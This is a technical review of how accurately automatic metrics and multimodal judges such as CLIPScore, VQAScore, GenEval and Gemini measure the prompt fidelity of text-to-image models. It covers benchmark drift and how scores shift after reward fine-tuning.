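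A statistically significant lead in average score doesn't mean that a model scores higher on most prompts. At one seed, PixArt-Sigma had a significantly higher average VQAScore than Stable Diffusion XL (87.16 against 86.01), but Stable Diffusion XL scored higher on 50% of the prompts and PixArt-Sigma on 49%. PixArt-Sigma had the higher average because its margins were larger on the prompts where it scored higher.

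### Agreement depends on the prompt

Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 12 metrics with the human ratings in T2I-CompBench++, using 2,400 images in eight categories. These are Spearman correlations for four of the scorers described above, along with the best of the 12:

| Category | CLIPScore | TIFA | VQAScore | BLIP-VQA | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
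| Colour | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | DA Score, 0.77 |
| Shape | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.39 | ImageReward, 0.52 |
| Texture | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.69 | ImageReward, 0.73 |
| 2D spatial | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.26 | VQAScore, 0.53 |
| 3D spatial | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.33 | DSG, 0.43 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.37 | HPS, 0.54 |
| Counting | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.44 | TIFA, 0.53 |
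| Complex prompts | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.37 | VQAScore, 0.64 |

None of the four metrics is best in every category, and CLIPScore is not the best in any. VQAScore is the most consistent, but its correlation for 3D relations is only 0.34. A developer using it could therefore detect a loss of accuracy in colour much more easily than in depth. The study did not include GenEval or UniDet, the detector that T2I-CompBench uses for spatial prompts.

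ImageReward and HPS lead in three categories, even though their developers fitted them to people's choices between images. This may be because people who choose between two images often choose the one that follows the prompt. It seems less likely that the two metrics lead because people give attractive images higher ratings for prompt match, since a beauty score that ignores the prompt never reached a correlation of 0.20 here.

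The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and methods built on them, which make more obvious mistakes than recent models. Even so, most of the scores from VQA models were close to the maximum of 1. Scores for two strong models would be even harder to tell apart.

### Agreement depends on how people give their ratings

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected more than 100,000 ratings of images from four models. People rated the images in four ways:

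- They gave each image a mark from 1 to 5.
- They marked which words of the prompt the image showed.
- They answered questions generated from the prompt.
- They chose between two images side by side.

About half of the 2,000 prompts came from existing datasets. The rest tested particular skills, such as counting or rendering text.

The prompts and the rating method can change which model human judges prefer. Wiles and colleagues compared the models Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5. On skill-based prompts, they found Imagen significantly better with all four rating methods. On prompts from existing datasets, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was significantly better when judges scored images from 1 to 5 or marked individual words, while Imagen was better when they answered questions or compared images side by side.

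The ranking of metrics changes too:

| | Correlation with 1-to-5 marks, existing prompts | Same, skill-based prompts | Pairwise accuracy, existing prompts | Same, skill-based prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.16 | 0.18 | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| TIFA | 0.34 | 0.32 | 41.7% | 53.2% |
| VQAScore | 0.54 | 0.57 | 73.1% | 76.5% |

TIFA's correlation with human judgments is about twice CLIPScore's, but its pairwise accuracy is lower. Ties probably explain much of this, because two images often get the same TIFA score even when people prefer one of them.

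VQAScore does best in all four columns, but it used Gemini Flash as its VQA model, while TIFA used the older PaLI. The choice of underlying models can also affect how well a metric agrees with people. On TIFA160, a smaller set of rated images, TIFA's correlation with human ratings was 0.60 when it used GPT-3 and mPLUG but only 0.43 when it used PaLM and PaLI.

### What changes when the prompt stays the same

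CLIPScore looks better in a test that compares many images for each prompt. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) built T2IScoreScore, which has 165 prompts, each with 4 to 76 images grouped by their errors. For the prompt "a boy in a green shirt poses with some fruit", one group has no fruit, another has a shirt of the wrong colour, and a third has both errors.

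Saxon and colleagues avoid some subjective judgments by comparing only images along paths where errors accumulate. People may disagree about whether missing fruit is worse than a blue shirt, but an image with both errors is clearly worse than an image with only one.

The two main measures are ordering and separation, both shown here multiplied by 100. Ordering is the Spearman correlation between the score and the number of errors, with the sign set so that higher is better. Separation is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if two groups have the same distribution of scores and 100 if the distributions do not overlap.

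| | Ordering, all images | Ordering, natural errors | Separation, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 69.3 | 90.3 |
| TIFA with mPLUG | 71.0 | 68.2 | 77.4 |
| TIFA with GPT-4V | 77.9 | 69.5 | 73.7 |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 79.6 | 73.0 | 76.6 |

"Natural errors" are mistakes that image generators made when given the original prompt. For other images, Saxon and colleagues either changed the prompt to produce an error or used photographs.

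Saxon and colleagues conclude that CLIPScore is about as good as methods that need far more computation. The ordering results support this for TIFA with its original VQA model, but the separation results are weaker evidence. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic ignores direction, so a metric can get a perfect score even if it consistently scores the wrong group higher. The statistic also favours metrics with continuous scores when the groups are small. Random continuous scores would average 57 with three images in each group, and would always get 100 with one image in each.

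Still, the ordering results help explain why CLIPScore does so poorly elsewhere. Its typical score varies by prompt, which lowers correlations calculated across many prompts but doesn't affect comparisons between images for the same prompt. A before-and-after test also compares images for the same prompts, so CLIPScore may be more useful there than its low correlations suggest, at least for errors that CLIP can recognise.

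### Where the errors come from

**Word order and attribute binding.** CLIP often fails to identify which words belong together. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduced ARO, a large set of tests for attributes, relations and word order. According to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), the problem appears when CLIP compares an image with a text, rather than when it encodes either one alone.

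When Ross and colleagues shuffled the words, CLIPScore fell less than the three other metrics they tested. CLIPScore's weak correlation for colour in Kasaei and colleagues' study (0.28, compared with 0.60 to 0.77 for the VQA-based metrics) fits the same explanation. Further training can help. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports a gain of 21.9% over CLIP on ARO's word-order test, but only 5.8% on its attribute test.

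**Questions that omit part of the prompt.** If the language model in TIFA writes no question about the cow's colour, a cow of the wrong colour does not lower the score. Wiles and colleagues tested a method in which the language model first identifies every word that an image could show, then writes a question for each. On the prompts from existing datasets, this raised the Pearson correlation with people's word marks from 0.21 to 0.28. Language models also invent questions about things the prompt never mentioned. After one further improvement, removing those questions raised the correlation with the 1-to-5 marks from 0.42 to 0.51.

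Many of TIFA's questions can be answered without the image. Ross and colleagues found that the expected answer was "yes" for 99.7% of its yes/no questions on COCO captions, and that the first option was correct in 94% of the multiple-choice questions. When they replaced the VQA model with a language model that never received the image, the scores were only slightly lower.

This shows that the expected answers are easy to guess, but not that VQA models always guess. When Ross and colleagues paired the questions with random images, the scores dropped sharply. The risk of guessing is probably greatest for images that are almost right. If a tuned model draws a convincing kitchen but leaves out the sink, a VQA model may still answer "yes" to "Is there a sink?" because kitchens usually have one.

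**Negation.** For a prompt specifying a scene without cars, DSG generated a question about whether there were cars and counted "yes" as the correct answer, so images without cars were marked wrong. People who rated the images word by word gave full marks to those from all four models, while DSG scored each image 0.25. TIFA is open to the same mistake because almost all its yes/no questions expect "yes". If tuning caused a model to start adding the unwanted cars, its score on such a metric could rise.

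**Counting and spatial relations.** An image of six birds matches almost everything in "five birds on a branch", so its whole-image vector may barely differ from that of an image with five. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reviews earlier tests in which CLIP-like models were unreliable at counting, negation and spatial relations. In Kasaei and colleagues' data, CLIPScore's correlation with human judgments was 0.22 for counting. Asking separate questions about the image helped, and TIFA, which does this, reached 0.53. For 3D relations, however, TIFA reached only 0.20. Its VQA model has to judge depth from a flat image, and asking about the relation separately does not make this easier.

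### How accurate are recent multimodal judges?

Newer benchmarks often give the whole evaluation to a large model that processes images and text. In *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Gemini-2.5-Pro receives a prompt, an image and a list of requirements. It decides whether the image meets each requirement and explains why.

To test the judge, Wang and colleagues asked five people to assess 1,200 cases from ten image generators. Each case was one requirement for one image, and the majority vote served as the correct answer. The table also shows how many of the 208 violated requirements each judge wrongly passed, which follows from the published error counts and human scores:

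| Judge | Agreement with majority | Cohen's kappa | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person (against the other four) | 94.8% | 0.78 | – |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 0.56 | 68 of 208 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 86% | 0.53 | 73 of 208 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76% | 0.21 | 128 of 208 |

Gemini agreed with people on 86% of the requirements. A program that always answered "satisfied" would have agreed on about 83%, because people judged that share of the requirements satisfied. Gemini is much more useful than such a program because it detected 65% of the violations, but it also wrongly failed about 10% of the satisfied requirements.

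These error rates make a real loss look smaller. Suppose tuning reduces the share of satisfied requirements by 10 percentage points. Gemini passes 90% of satisfied requirements and 35% of violated ones, so the score it gives would fall by only 10 × (0.90 − 0.35) = 5.5 points. Qwen's would fall by about 2.2 points. This assumes tuning doesn't change the judge's error rates, which may be too optimistic.

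Qwen nevertheless ranked the ten generators almost as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. This was easy because the generators' human scores varied widely, from 61% to 94%. If tuning lowered a generator's human score by 3 points, Qwen's score would change by only about 0.7 points.

Gemini's ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the human one, but it ordered three generators of similar quality differently. People gave FLUX.2-dev 87.5%, ahead of Imagen-4.0-Ultra (85.8%) and Z-Image (84.2%), while Gemini gave it 82.5% and put it behind both. With only 120 cases per generator, this may be chance, but Gemini could also be underrating FLUX.2-dev's images.

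Wang and colleagues sorted the 168 disagreements between Gemini and the majority by cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Several conditions or logical combinations | 28.6% |
| Ambiguous positions, relations or actions | 24.4% |
| Borderline visual evidence | 21.4% |
| Reading or rendering of text | 13.1% |
| Subjective or vague requirement | 12.5% |

Combinations and relations, which are difficult for the older metrics, account for just over half of the disagreements. Gemini's agreement with people was highest for style (90%) and lowest for logical reasoning (80%).

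Smaller judges have improved as well. Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *DynEval*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 250,000 assessments written by a much larger model, without human ratings. They then compared it with other metrics on seven datasets that do have human ratings. These are Spearman correlations for three of them:

| | TIFA images | GenEval images | T2I-Eval-Bench |
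|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GenEval | – | 0.48 | – |
| GenEval 2 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| DynEval-4B | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

GenEval does only modestly well on its own type of prompt, partly because it has become less accurate as image generators have changed. Marjit and colleagues also report good results on four more benchmarks, but they state that these lack human annotations, so the results provide little evidence about agreement with people.

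DynEval's overall score is the average of its prompt-match and image-quality scores. This may suit a general comparison, but after tuning a developer should look at the two scores separately. If prompt match fell by half a point and quality rose by half a point, the overall score would not change.

### The limit set by human disagreement

Disagreement among human raters limits how closely any metric can match their judgments. Wiles and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For ratings of single images, alpha ranged from 0.36 to 0.82, depending on the image generator, the prompts and the rating method. For side-by-side choices, it averaged 0.45 over all the prompts from existing datasets, and only 0.47 over the subset on which ratings of single images were most consistent.

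Some prompts are hard to judge by any method. A rater who does not know the drink Irn-Bru cannot easily check "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf", and people differ on what counts as "a futuristic sculpture". The rating method adds more disagreement. Wiles and colleagues found that, even on the prompts with the most consistent ratings, people's ratings of single images predicted their side-by-side choices only about 70% of the time.

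Noise in the human ratings lowers the highest correlation that a metric can reach. If half of the variance in the ratings reflects real differences in fidelity and half is rater noise, even a perfect metric would have a Pearson correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71. A correlation of 0.55 would then be about 78% of the maximum.

Averaging over more people and images reduces the noise but requires many judgments. Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from their 1,200 cases and ranked the ten generators again. With 100 to 200 cases, the average correlation with the full human ranking was only 0.59 to 0.73. It reached 0.90 to 0.93 with 600 to 800 cases (3,000 to 4,000 individual judgments). Distinguishing two nearly equal models takes far more. In the invented example with 80% and 77% faithful images, even an error-free judge would need about 2,900 images per model for an 80%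 chance of detecting the loss.

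## Do the scores stay accurate as image generators change?

Researchers measure how well a metric agrees with human judgments using images from the generators available at the time. The judge model inside the metric then stays the same, while newer generators produce images that look different. If this makes a fixed benchmark less accurate, researchers call it benchmark drift. GenEval is the best-documented case because researchers compared it with human judgments in 2023 and again in 2025. Reward fine-tuning also changes how images look, so the same problem could affect a comparison of scores from before and after tuning.

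### The GenEval 2 audit

In the 2023 comparison, Ghosh and colleagues had five people annotate each of 1,200 images. Two thirds came from the generators Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL, and the rest were web images that CLIP retrieved for the prompts. GenEval agreed with the annotators on 83% of images, while the annotators agreed with each other on 88%. GenEval's agreement rose to 91% on the 860 images where all five annotators gave the same verdict.

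Kamath and colleagues published a much larger audit in December 2025. They collected one image from each of eight generators for each of the 553 GenEval prompts. Six of the generators were built to work with rewritten prompts, so the researchers also collected a second set of images from those six using rewritten prompts. Three people judged each of the 7,742 images, for a total of 23,226 annotations.

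The annotators answered yes or no to whether the image matched the prompt and whether it was of good quality, with well-formed objects. Only the first answer counted. Kamath and colleagues asked the second question to help annotators judge the match separately from quality, so that a badly drawn cow would not count as a missing cow. The majority decided each case, and all three annotators agreed in 85.1% of cases.

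These are the results without rewriting, in percent. The gap is the human score minus the GenEval score, calculated before rounding:

| Generator | GenEval score | Faithful according to people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
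| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

The gap was about three points or less for the two oldest generators and reached 17.7 points for Gemini. By comparison, new generators often beat the previous best GenEval score by only two or three points.

The errors also change the ranking. Bagel's GenEval score is 3.4 points higher than Gemini's, but the share of images that people judged faithful is 5.4 points higher for Gemini. With 553 images per generator, chance could easily produce a 3.4-point lead but would rarely produce the 5.4-point lead in the human scores. A developer who chose by GenEval score would probably have picked the less faithful generator.

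GenEval scores can also fail to show a real difference between models. With rewritten prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev score almost the same (79.2 and 79.6), but people judged 85.9% of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's images faithful, compared with 95.3% of FLUX.1-dev's.

### How much of the gap is drift?

Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to the changing look of generated images. Part of it could also be simple arithmetic. Let $h$ be the share of images that are faithful, $m$ the share of faithful images that the benchmark wrongly fails, and $f$ the share of unfaithful images that it wrongly passes. The expected score is:

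$$S = h\,(1-m) + (1-h)\,f$$

If $m$ is 20% and $f$ is 19% for every generator, the formula gives 44.9 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 53.5 for Stable Diffusion XL, 63.6 for FLUX.1-dev and 75.8 for Gemini, all within a point of the real scores. More than half of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images are unfaithful, so the judge wrongly passes enough of them to offset the faithful images it wrongly fails. Nearly all of Gemini's images are faithful, so there are few wrong passes to offset the wrong failures. The gap can therefore grow even if the judge is no worse at inspecting newer images.

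Constant error rates do not fully explain the scores, however. The other four generators score about 4 to 6 points higher than the formula predicts. People judge Qwen-Image and Gemini to be almost equally faithful, so constant error rates would give them nearly equal scores, but their scores differ by 6 points. If $f$ is 19% for both, GenEval wrongly fails about 13% of Qwen-Image's faithful images and 20% of Gemini's.

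GenEval ranks generators incorrectly because its error rate depends on which generator made the images. For comparing models, this variation matters more than the size of the error. A benchmark that failed a fifth of all faithful images from every generator would give scores that were too low, but it would usually still rank the generators correctly.

### Why faithful images fail

GenEval's detector was trained on COCO photographs, in which objects mostly appear in their usual places. Kamath and colleagues show an image generated by Bagel with a toothbrush in the position the prompt specified. The detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, probably because toothbrushes in COCO tend to appear in bathrooms and people's hands, and birds in the sky. Many GenEval prompts combine objects at random, so a generator that follows them well will often produce scenes unlike anything in COCO.

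Unusual colours cause similar errors. *Echo-4o* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "green hotdog", which the detector often gets wrong even when the image is correct, because hot dogs are rarely green. The separate colour check with CLIP can also fail, because the detector's outline sometimes includes the holes in an object, so the cutout that CLIP receives contains some of the background colour.

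GenEval's rules for position and counting can also misjudge images. GenEval requires some distance between two objects, so it may reject a natural picture of a suitcase under a table, where the boxes around the objects overlap heavily. If one apple partly hides another, the detector may count too few.

Ghosh and colleagues described some of these problems when they introduced the benchmark, including errors with holes, overlapping objects and clip art. They also noted that simple artistic drawings differed from the detector's training images. These errors mattered less when most failures were real mistakes by the generator.

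A later audit shows how common wrong failures have become. Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, present a system that checks each image against the prompt's requirements and then edits it or draws a new one if something is missing. GenEval failed 227 of the system's images. Mun and colleagues gave these to a newer judge, GPT-5.5, which passed 190 of them (84%):

| Category | Failed by GenEval | Passed by GPT-5.5 |
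|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | 90 | 75 |
| Colours | 41 | 29 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| Single object | 3 | 3 |

In several of the examples, the detector missed an object altogether, such as a blue carrot, a black teddy bear or a yellow stop sign.

The 84% is the share of GenEval's failing verdicts that GPT-5.5 overturned, not, as Mun and colleagues point out, the share of faithful images that GenEval fails. If GPT-5.5 was right, and the 1,985 images that GenEval passed out of its usual 2,212 were all faithful, then GenEval failed 190 of 2,175 faithful images, or about 9%.

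The audit has two other limitations. Most of the images had already passed the system's own checks, so real errors were probably rare among them. GPT-5.5 also re-examined only the failures, so its verdicts could only raise the score. In the UniGenBench++ test, the related GPT-5.6 missed about a third of the violated requirements. If GPT-5.5 also passed a third of the unfaithful images here, about 55 of the 227 images GenEval failed were unfaithful, and GenEval was still wrong to fail the rest, about three quarters.

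### What developers do with GenEval now

Ye and colleagues observed in 2025 that many models score between 0.8 and 0.9 on GenEval, and took this as a sign that the benchmark had become too easy. The audit supports this, since people judged about 95% or more of the images from the four newest generators faithful when the prompts were rewritten. But the audit also suggests that GenEval's errors keep the scores from going much higher, because a perfect generator would score only 0.80 with the error rates in the formula above.

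Ye and colleagues therefore built GenEval++, which has 280 harder prompts and uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. An image passes only if it meets every requirement. Because the prompts ask for a photo, anime-style images fail even if they contain the right objects. If tuning made a model's photos look like cartoons, a lower GenEval++ score could correctly reflect that change, while a lower GenEval score would reflect only the detector's difficulty with drawings.

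Some developers no longer rely on the original GenEval benchmark. Mun and colleagues treat it as secondary, and *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the technical report of an open image generator, gives GenEval scores "for reference only". One configuration of that generator scored 0.92, while the stronger model its developers released scored 0.85. They also compared six recent generators, and GPT-Image-2 was the one people liked best but ranked in the middle on GenEval.

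This comparison is weaker evidence of drift than the GenEval 2 audit. People who vote for the better of two images consider beauty as well as fidelity, so the most popular generator may not be the most faithful. The ranking also depends on which generators are included. In a longer list of 14 models in *Boogu-Image-0.1*, GPT-Image-2 is second, with 0.89 to the leader's 0.90. The developers still used GenEval for the narrower purpose of comparing text encoders of different sizes, with the training data and image network design almost unchanged.

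### Do VQA-based metrics drift too?

Replacing the detector with a VQA model does not solve the problem permanently. Kamath and colleagues tested this on GenEval 2, their new benchmark of 800 prompts. Each prompt contains three to ten "atoms", single requirements such as an object, an attribute, a number or a relation. For half of the prompts, a person marked which atoms each generator's image showed. An image counted as correct only if it showed every atom in its prompt.

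They then calculated VQAScore with three versions of the judge model Qwen-VL and measured its AUROC separately for each generator. The AUROC was high for generators released before the judge and fell for those released after it. Only the two older versions can test this, because the third, Qwen3-VL, came out after all eight generators.

The results for the oldest generators are also uncertain. People judged only 10 of Stable Diffusion 2.1's 400 images (2.5%) correct, and AUROC is imprecise when one of the two groups is so small.

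Kamath and colleagues' own metric, Soft-TIFA, combines TIFA's separate questions with VQAScore's use of probabilities. A template writes one question for each atom, so no part of the prompt is left out. If $P(a_i)$ is the probability that the VQA model gives to the expected answer for atom $i$, and there are $N$ atoms, the two versions of the score are:

$$\text{Soft-TIFA}_{\text{AM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(a_i) \qquad \text{Soft-TIFA}_{\text{GM}} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(a_i)\Big)^{1/N}$$

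The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of atoms that are correct. The geometric mean (GM) penalises an image more heavily for a single failed atom, as the product in T2I-CompBench does. For example, a generator might draw a green umbrella and a red cow for the prompt "a red umbrella and a green cow". If the VQA model gives 0.98 to each object and 0.10 to each colour, the AM is 0.54 and the GM is 0.31.

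These are the AUROC values over all eight generators, in percent:

| Judge model | TIFA | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA (GM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (August 2024) | 89.8 | 87.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) | 90.0 | 88.1 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-VL (September 2025) | 91.6 | 92.4 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 91.2 | 90.6 |

With Qwen3-VL, Soft-TIFA reaches 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. It also depends less on the age of the Qwen model. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a question about one atom is easier to answer correctly when the image looks unfamiliar. With GPT-4o, however, VQAScore does slightly better.

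Kamath and colleagues warn that Soft-TIFA may also drift if images change more over a longer period. A high AUROC also does not mean that the scores are accurate. The geometric mean gives Gemini 44.6%, although people judged only 31.0% of its images fully correct, partly because one failed atom lowers the geometric mean less when a prompt has many atoms. If nine atoms get 0.98 and one gets 0.05, the score is still 0.73. The arithmetic mean is closer to the share of atoms that people judged correct, at 82.8% against 84.4% for Gemini.

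Some kinds of requirement remain difficult to score accurately. For actions such as "chasing", the four newest generators averaged 65.0% in human ratings but only 31.4% with Soft-TIFA. If Soft-TIFA already fails most of a model's correct images of actions, the score might hardly change when the model gets worse at drawing them.

### From new generators to tuned ones

The audit compared released generators with each other and did not test any model before and after reward fine-tuning. Its results plausibly apply to tuned models, but the errors may be smaller because a tuned model usually remains much closer to its original than Gemini is to Stable Diffusion 2.1.

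An invented example shows what could go wrong. It uses the formula above, with $f$ at 19% throughout:

| | Faithful images | Faithful images wrongly failed | Expected GenEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 13% | 0.80 |
| Tuned, in a style the detector handles badly | 90% | 20% | 0.74 |
| Tuned, in a style the detector handles well | 80% | 5% | 0.80 |

The first tuned model follows prompts as well as the original, but its score falls by 6 points because its style has changed. The second has lost 10 points of fidelity, but its score stays the same. The plain, pale backgrounds in Zhang and Liu's example of tuning without a KL penalty might also keep a score from falling when fidelity does, because an object is probably easier to detect when nothing else is in the picture.

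The audit's rewritten prompts offer a partial test. They change a generator's output without changing its weights, so we can compare the improvement on GenEval with the improvement people saw:

| Generator | Change in human score | Change in GenEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | +10.7 | +9.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | +15.8 | +12.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | +22.2 | +16.7 |
| Bagel | +7.4 | +7.3 |
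| Qwen-Image | +2.4 | +5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | +3.6 | +6.7 |

GenEval showed an improvement in all six cases, but its estimates of the size were off by up to 5.5 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. An error that large could hide a small loss of fidelity after tuning.

Comparing Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version tuned on GenEval gives more direct evidence. The tuned model's published score of 0.95 is higher than any generator's in the audit, even though people judged up to 96.7% of those generators' images faithful. This suggests that the tuned model also learned to draw objects in a way the detector recognises easily.

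*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared the two versions on 398 new prompts. For each prompt, people judged one image from the tuned model and one from the original, without knowing which was which. They found the tuned model's images correct more often, by 5.5 points, even though a vision-language model had picked each of the original model's images from 16 attempts. An automatic judge that used GenEval's rules with a newer detector, OWLv2, gave the tuned model a lead almost twice as large. It wrongly failed more of the original model's correct images than of the tuned model's.

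OWLv2 was not used in training, so the tuned model had not simply adapted to one detector's errors. A judge based on the VQA model Qwen3-VL was wrong in the other direction and showed no lead. Bhatnagar found that this judge accepted more of the mistakes in the images that the vision-language model had picked. Because the images were selected, the comparison is less direct than a test on random images from the model before and after tuning.

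The two kinds of judge sometimes agree about a trained model. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) describes a way to train a generator's text encoder so that short prompts work as well as rewritten ones. After training, the share of prompts that passed GenEval's official detector rose by 9.2 points, and the share that passed a newer vision-language judge rose by 7.7. The training used distillation instead of a GenEval reward, so the model had less opportunity to learn what the detector recognises.

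## Do alignment scores fall when a model is tuned for looks, lettering or another narrow goal?

Alignment scores sometimes fall, but the size and even the direction of the change depend on the metric. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score fell 9 points after tuning on the preference reward PickScore, while its CLIPScore barely changed. After tuning for lettering, both scores rose slightly.

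An alignment metric is most likely to work as an outside check in cases like these, because the training does not optimize for it. The model isn't directly rewarded for images that the metric's judge model overrates, although it may still drift towards them by accident. The check is less independent if the reward and the metric share a judge model. HPS and PickScore are both versions of CLIP trained further on people's choices, so CLIPScore is not a fully held-out metric for either.

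### Training on looks alone

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) report an extreme case in *PRDP*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise the LAION aesthetic score, using DDPO, an early policy-gradient method with no KL penalty. The aesthetic score is computed from the image alone, so ignoring the prompt doesn't lower it. They used the names of 45 common animals as prompts and scored 512 images in each of 250 rounds, or 128,000 in total. By the end, the model produced similar pictures for every animal.

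Deng and colleagues' own method, PRDP, does include a KL penalty. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), the model ignored the prompts in the same way. With a strong penalty (β = 10), it still generated the right animals, and its aesthetic score was well above the original model's.

Deng and colleagues used HPSv2 and PickScore, averaged over 64 images per prompt, to track how well images matched the prompt. In the PRDP runs, both scores rose as the penalty got stronger. Both also respond to how good an image looks, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from prompt fidelity. The study used none of the five alignment metrics.

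All five would probably have detected a collapse this complete. If a model draws the same animal for 45 different names, it is right for only one of them, or about 2%. CLIPScore is also best at detecting wrong objects. GenEval could test only the animals its detector knows, but it would presumably mark nearly all of those images as wrong.

A developer would notice some damage immediately because the reward used in training falls. When Deng and colleagues ran DDPO on more than 100,000 prompts with HPSv2 as the reward, the model produced irrelevant pictures or plain noise, and its HPSv2 score on the training prompts fell from 0.269 to 0.246.

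### Training on human preference: Janus-Pro

Preference rewards do receive the prompt, so the damage is usually less obvious. Hong and colleagues studied this with Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained it for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

- HPS, the preference reward.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the objects named in the prompt. As *IRIS* (2025) describes this type of reward, it also compares the number of objects found with the number requested.
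- HPS and Grounding DINO together.
- ORM (output reward model), a multimodal model that its developers fine-tuned to answer "Yes" only if the image matches the whole prompt.

Eight scores were tracked during training. HPS, PickScore, the aesthetic score and DeQA (a model that rates image quality) mainly measure looks or preference. Grounding DINO, ORM and VQAScore measure the match with the prompt. UnifiedReward, a multimodal model that grades images, measures both.

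| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Grounding DINO, ORM |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO (also ORM in the 7B model) | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | moderate, steadier gains | – |

VQAScore, PickScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. Hong and colleagues show the HPS run only up to step 1,200 because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

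The difference between ORM and VQAScore is surprising because their formulas are almost the same. ORM's score is

$$R_{\mathrm{ORM}} = \frac{P_{\mathrm{Yes}}}{P_{\mathrm{Yes}} + P_{\mathrm{No}}}$$

which differs from VQAScore only in ignoring answers other than "Yes" and "No". The disagreement therefore probably comes from the judge models, and perhaps from the prompts. For the 7B model, the published curves show each score on a single category of prompts: ORM on spatial relations, Grounding DINO on textures and VQAScore on counting. Tuning could have harmed one of these abilities more than another.

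Hong and colleagues had no human ratings of prompt fidelity, but they describe the HPS-trained model's images as oversaturated, with objects less accurate and less well placed. Malformed objects alone probably don't explain the lower scores from the detector and ORM, since both usually gave clean and defective images the same score in the test on 202 image pairs. The strange colours may have caused scoring errors in both, but a real loss of fidelity seems more likely. If so, VQAScore would have missed it unless its curve also fell, and "no consistent upward trend" could describe a falling curve.

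### The same reward can help a small model and harm a larger one

Hong and colleagues also tested the trained models on two benchmarks with other judges. WISE uses GPT-4o to rate how consistent an image is with its prompt, how realistic it is and how good it looks. LMM4LMM uses two fine-tuned models, one for "correspondence" (the match with the prompt) and one for "perception" (clarity, authenticity and beauty). These are the scores before and after training on HPS:

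| | 1B, before | 1B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE consistency | 0.242 | 0.296 | 0.434 | 0.416 |
| WISE realism | 0.355 | 0.452 | 0.547 | 0.475 |
| WISE aesthetic | 0.379 | 0.612 | 0.553 | 0.653 |
| LMM4LMM correspondence | 0.506 | 0.507 | 0.542 | 0.521 |
| LMM4LMM perception | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.439 | 0.436 |

Consistency rose in the small model and fell in the larger one. On both benchmarks, the match with the prompt moved in the same direction as realism or perception. One explanation is that the untuned small model often drew things too poorly to recognise, so clearer pictures made more of the content visible. The larger model had less to gain from clearer pictures, and the harm from HPS outweighed that gain.

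The prompts also differ. WISE tests world knowledge with prompts such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", for which the image should show mooncakes. A model could get better at drawing recognisable mooncakes while getting worse at drawing the right number of objects in the right positions, so the rise in the 1B model's WISE consistency does not contradict the fall in its detector score.

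The 7B model's consistency fell only when HPS was the sole reward. It rose slightly with Grounding DINO (0.445) or ORM (0.442), and most with HPS and Grounding DINO together (0.478). Adding a reward for prompt fidelity seems to have prevented the loss, although images from the combined training were still oversaturated.

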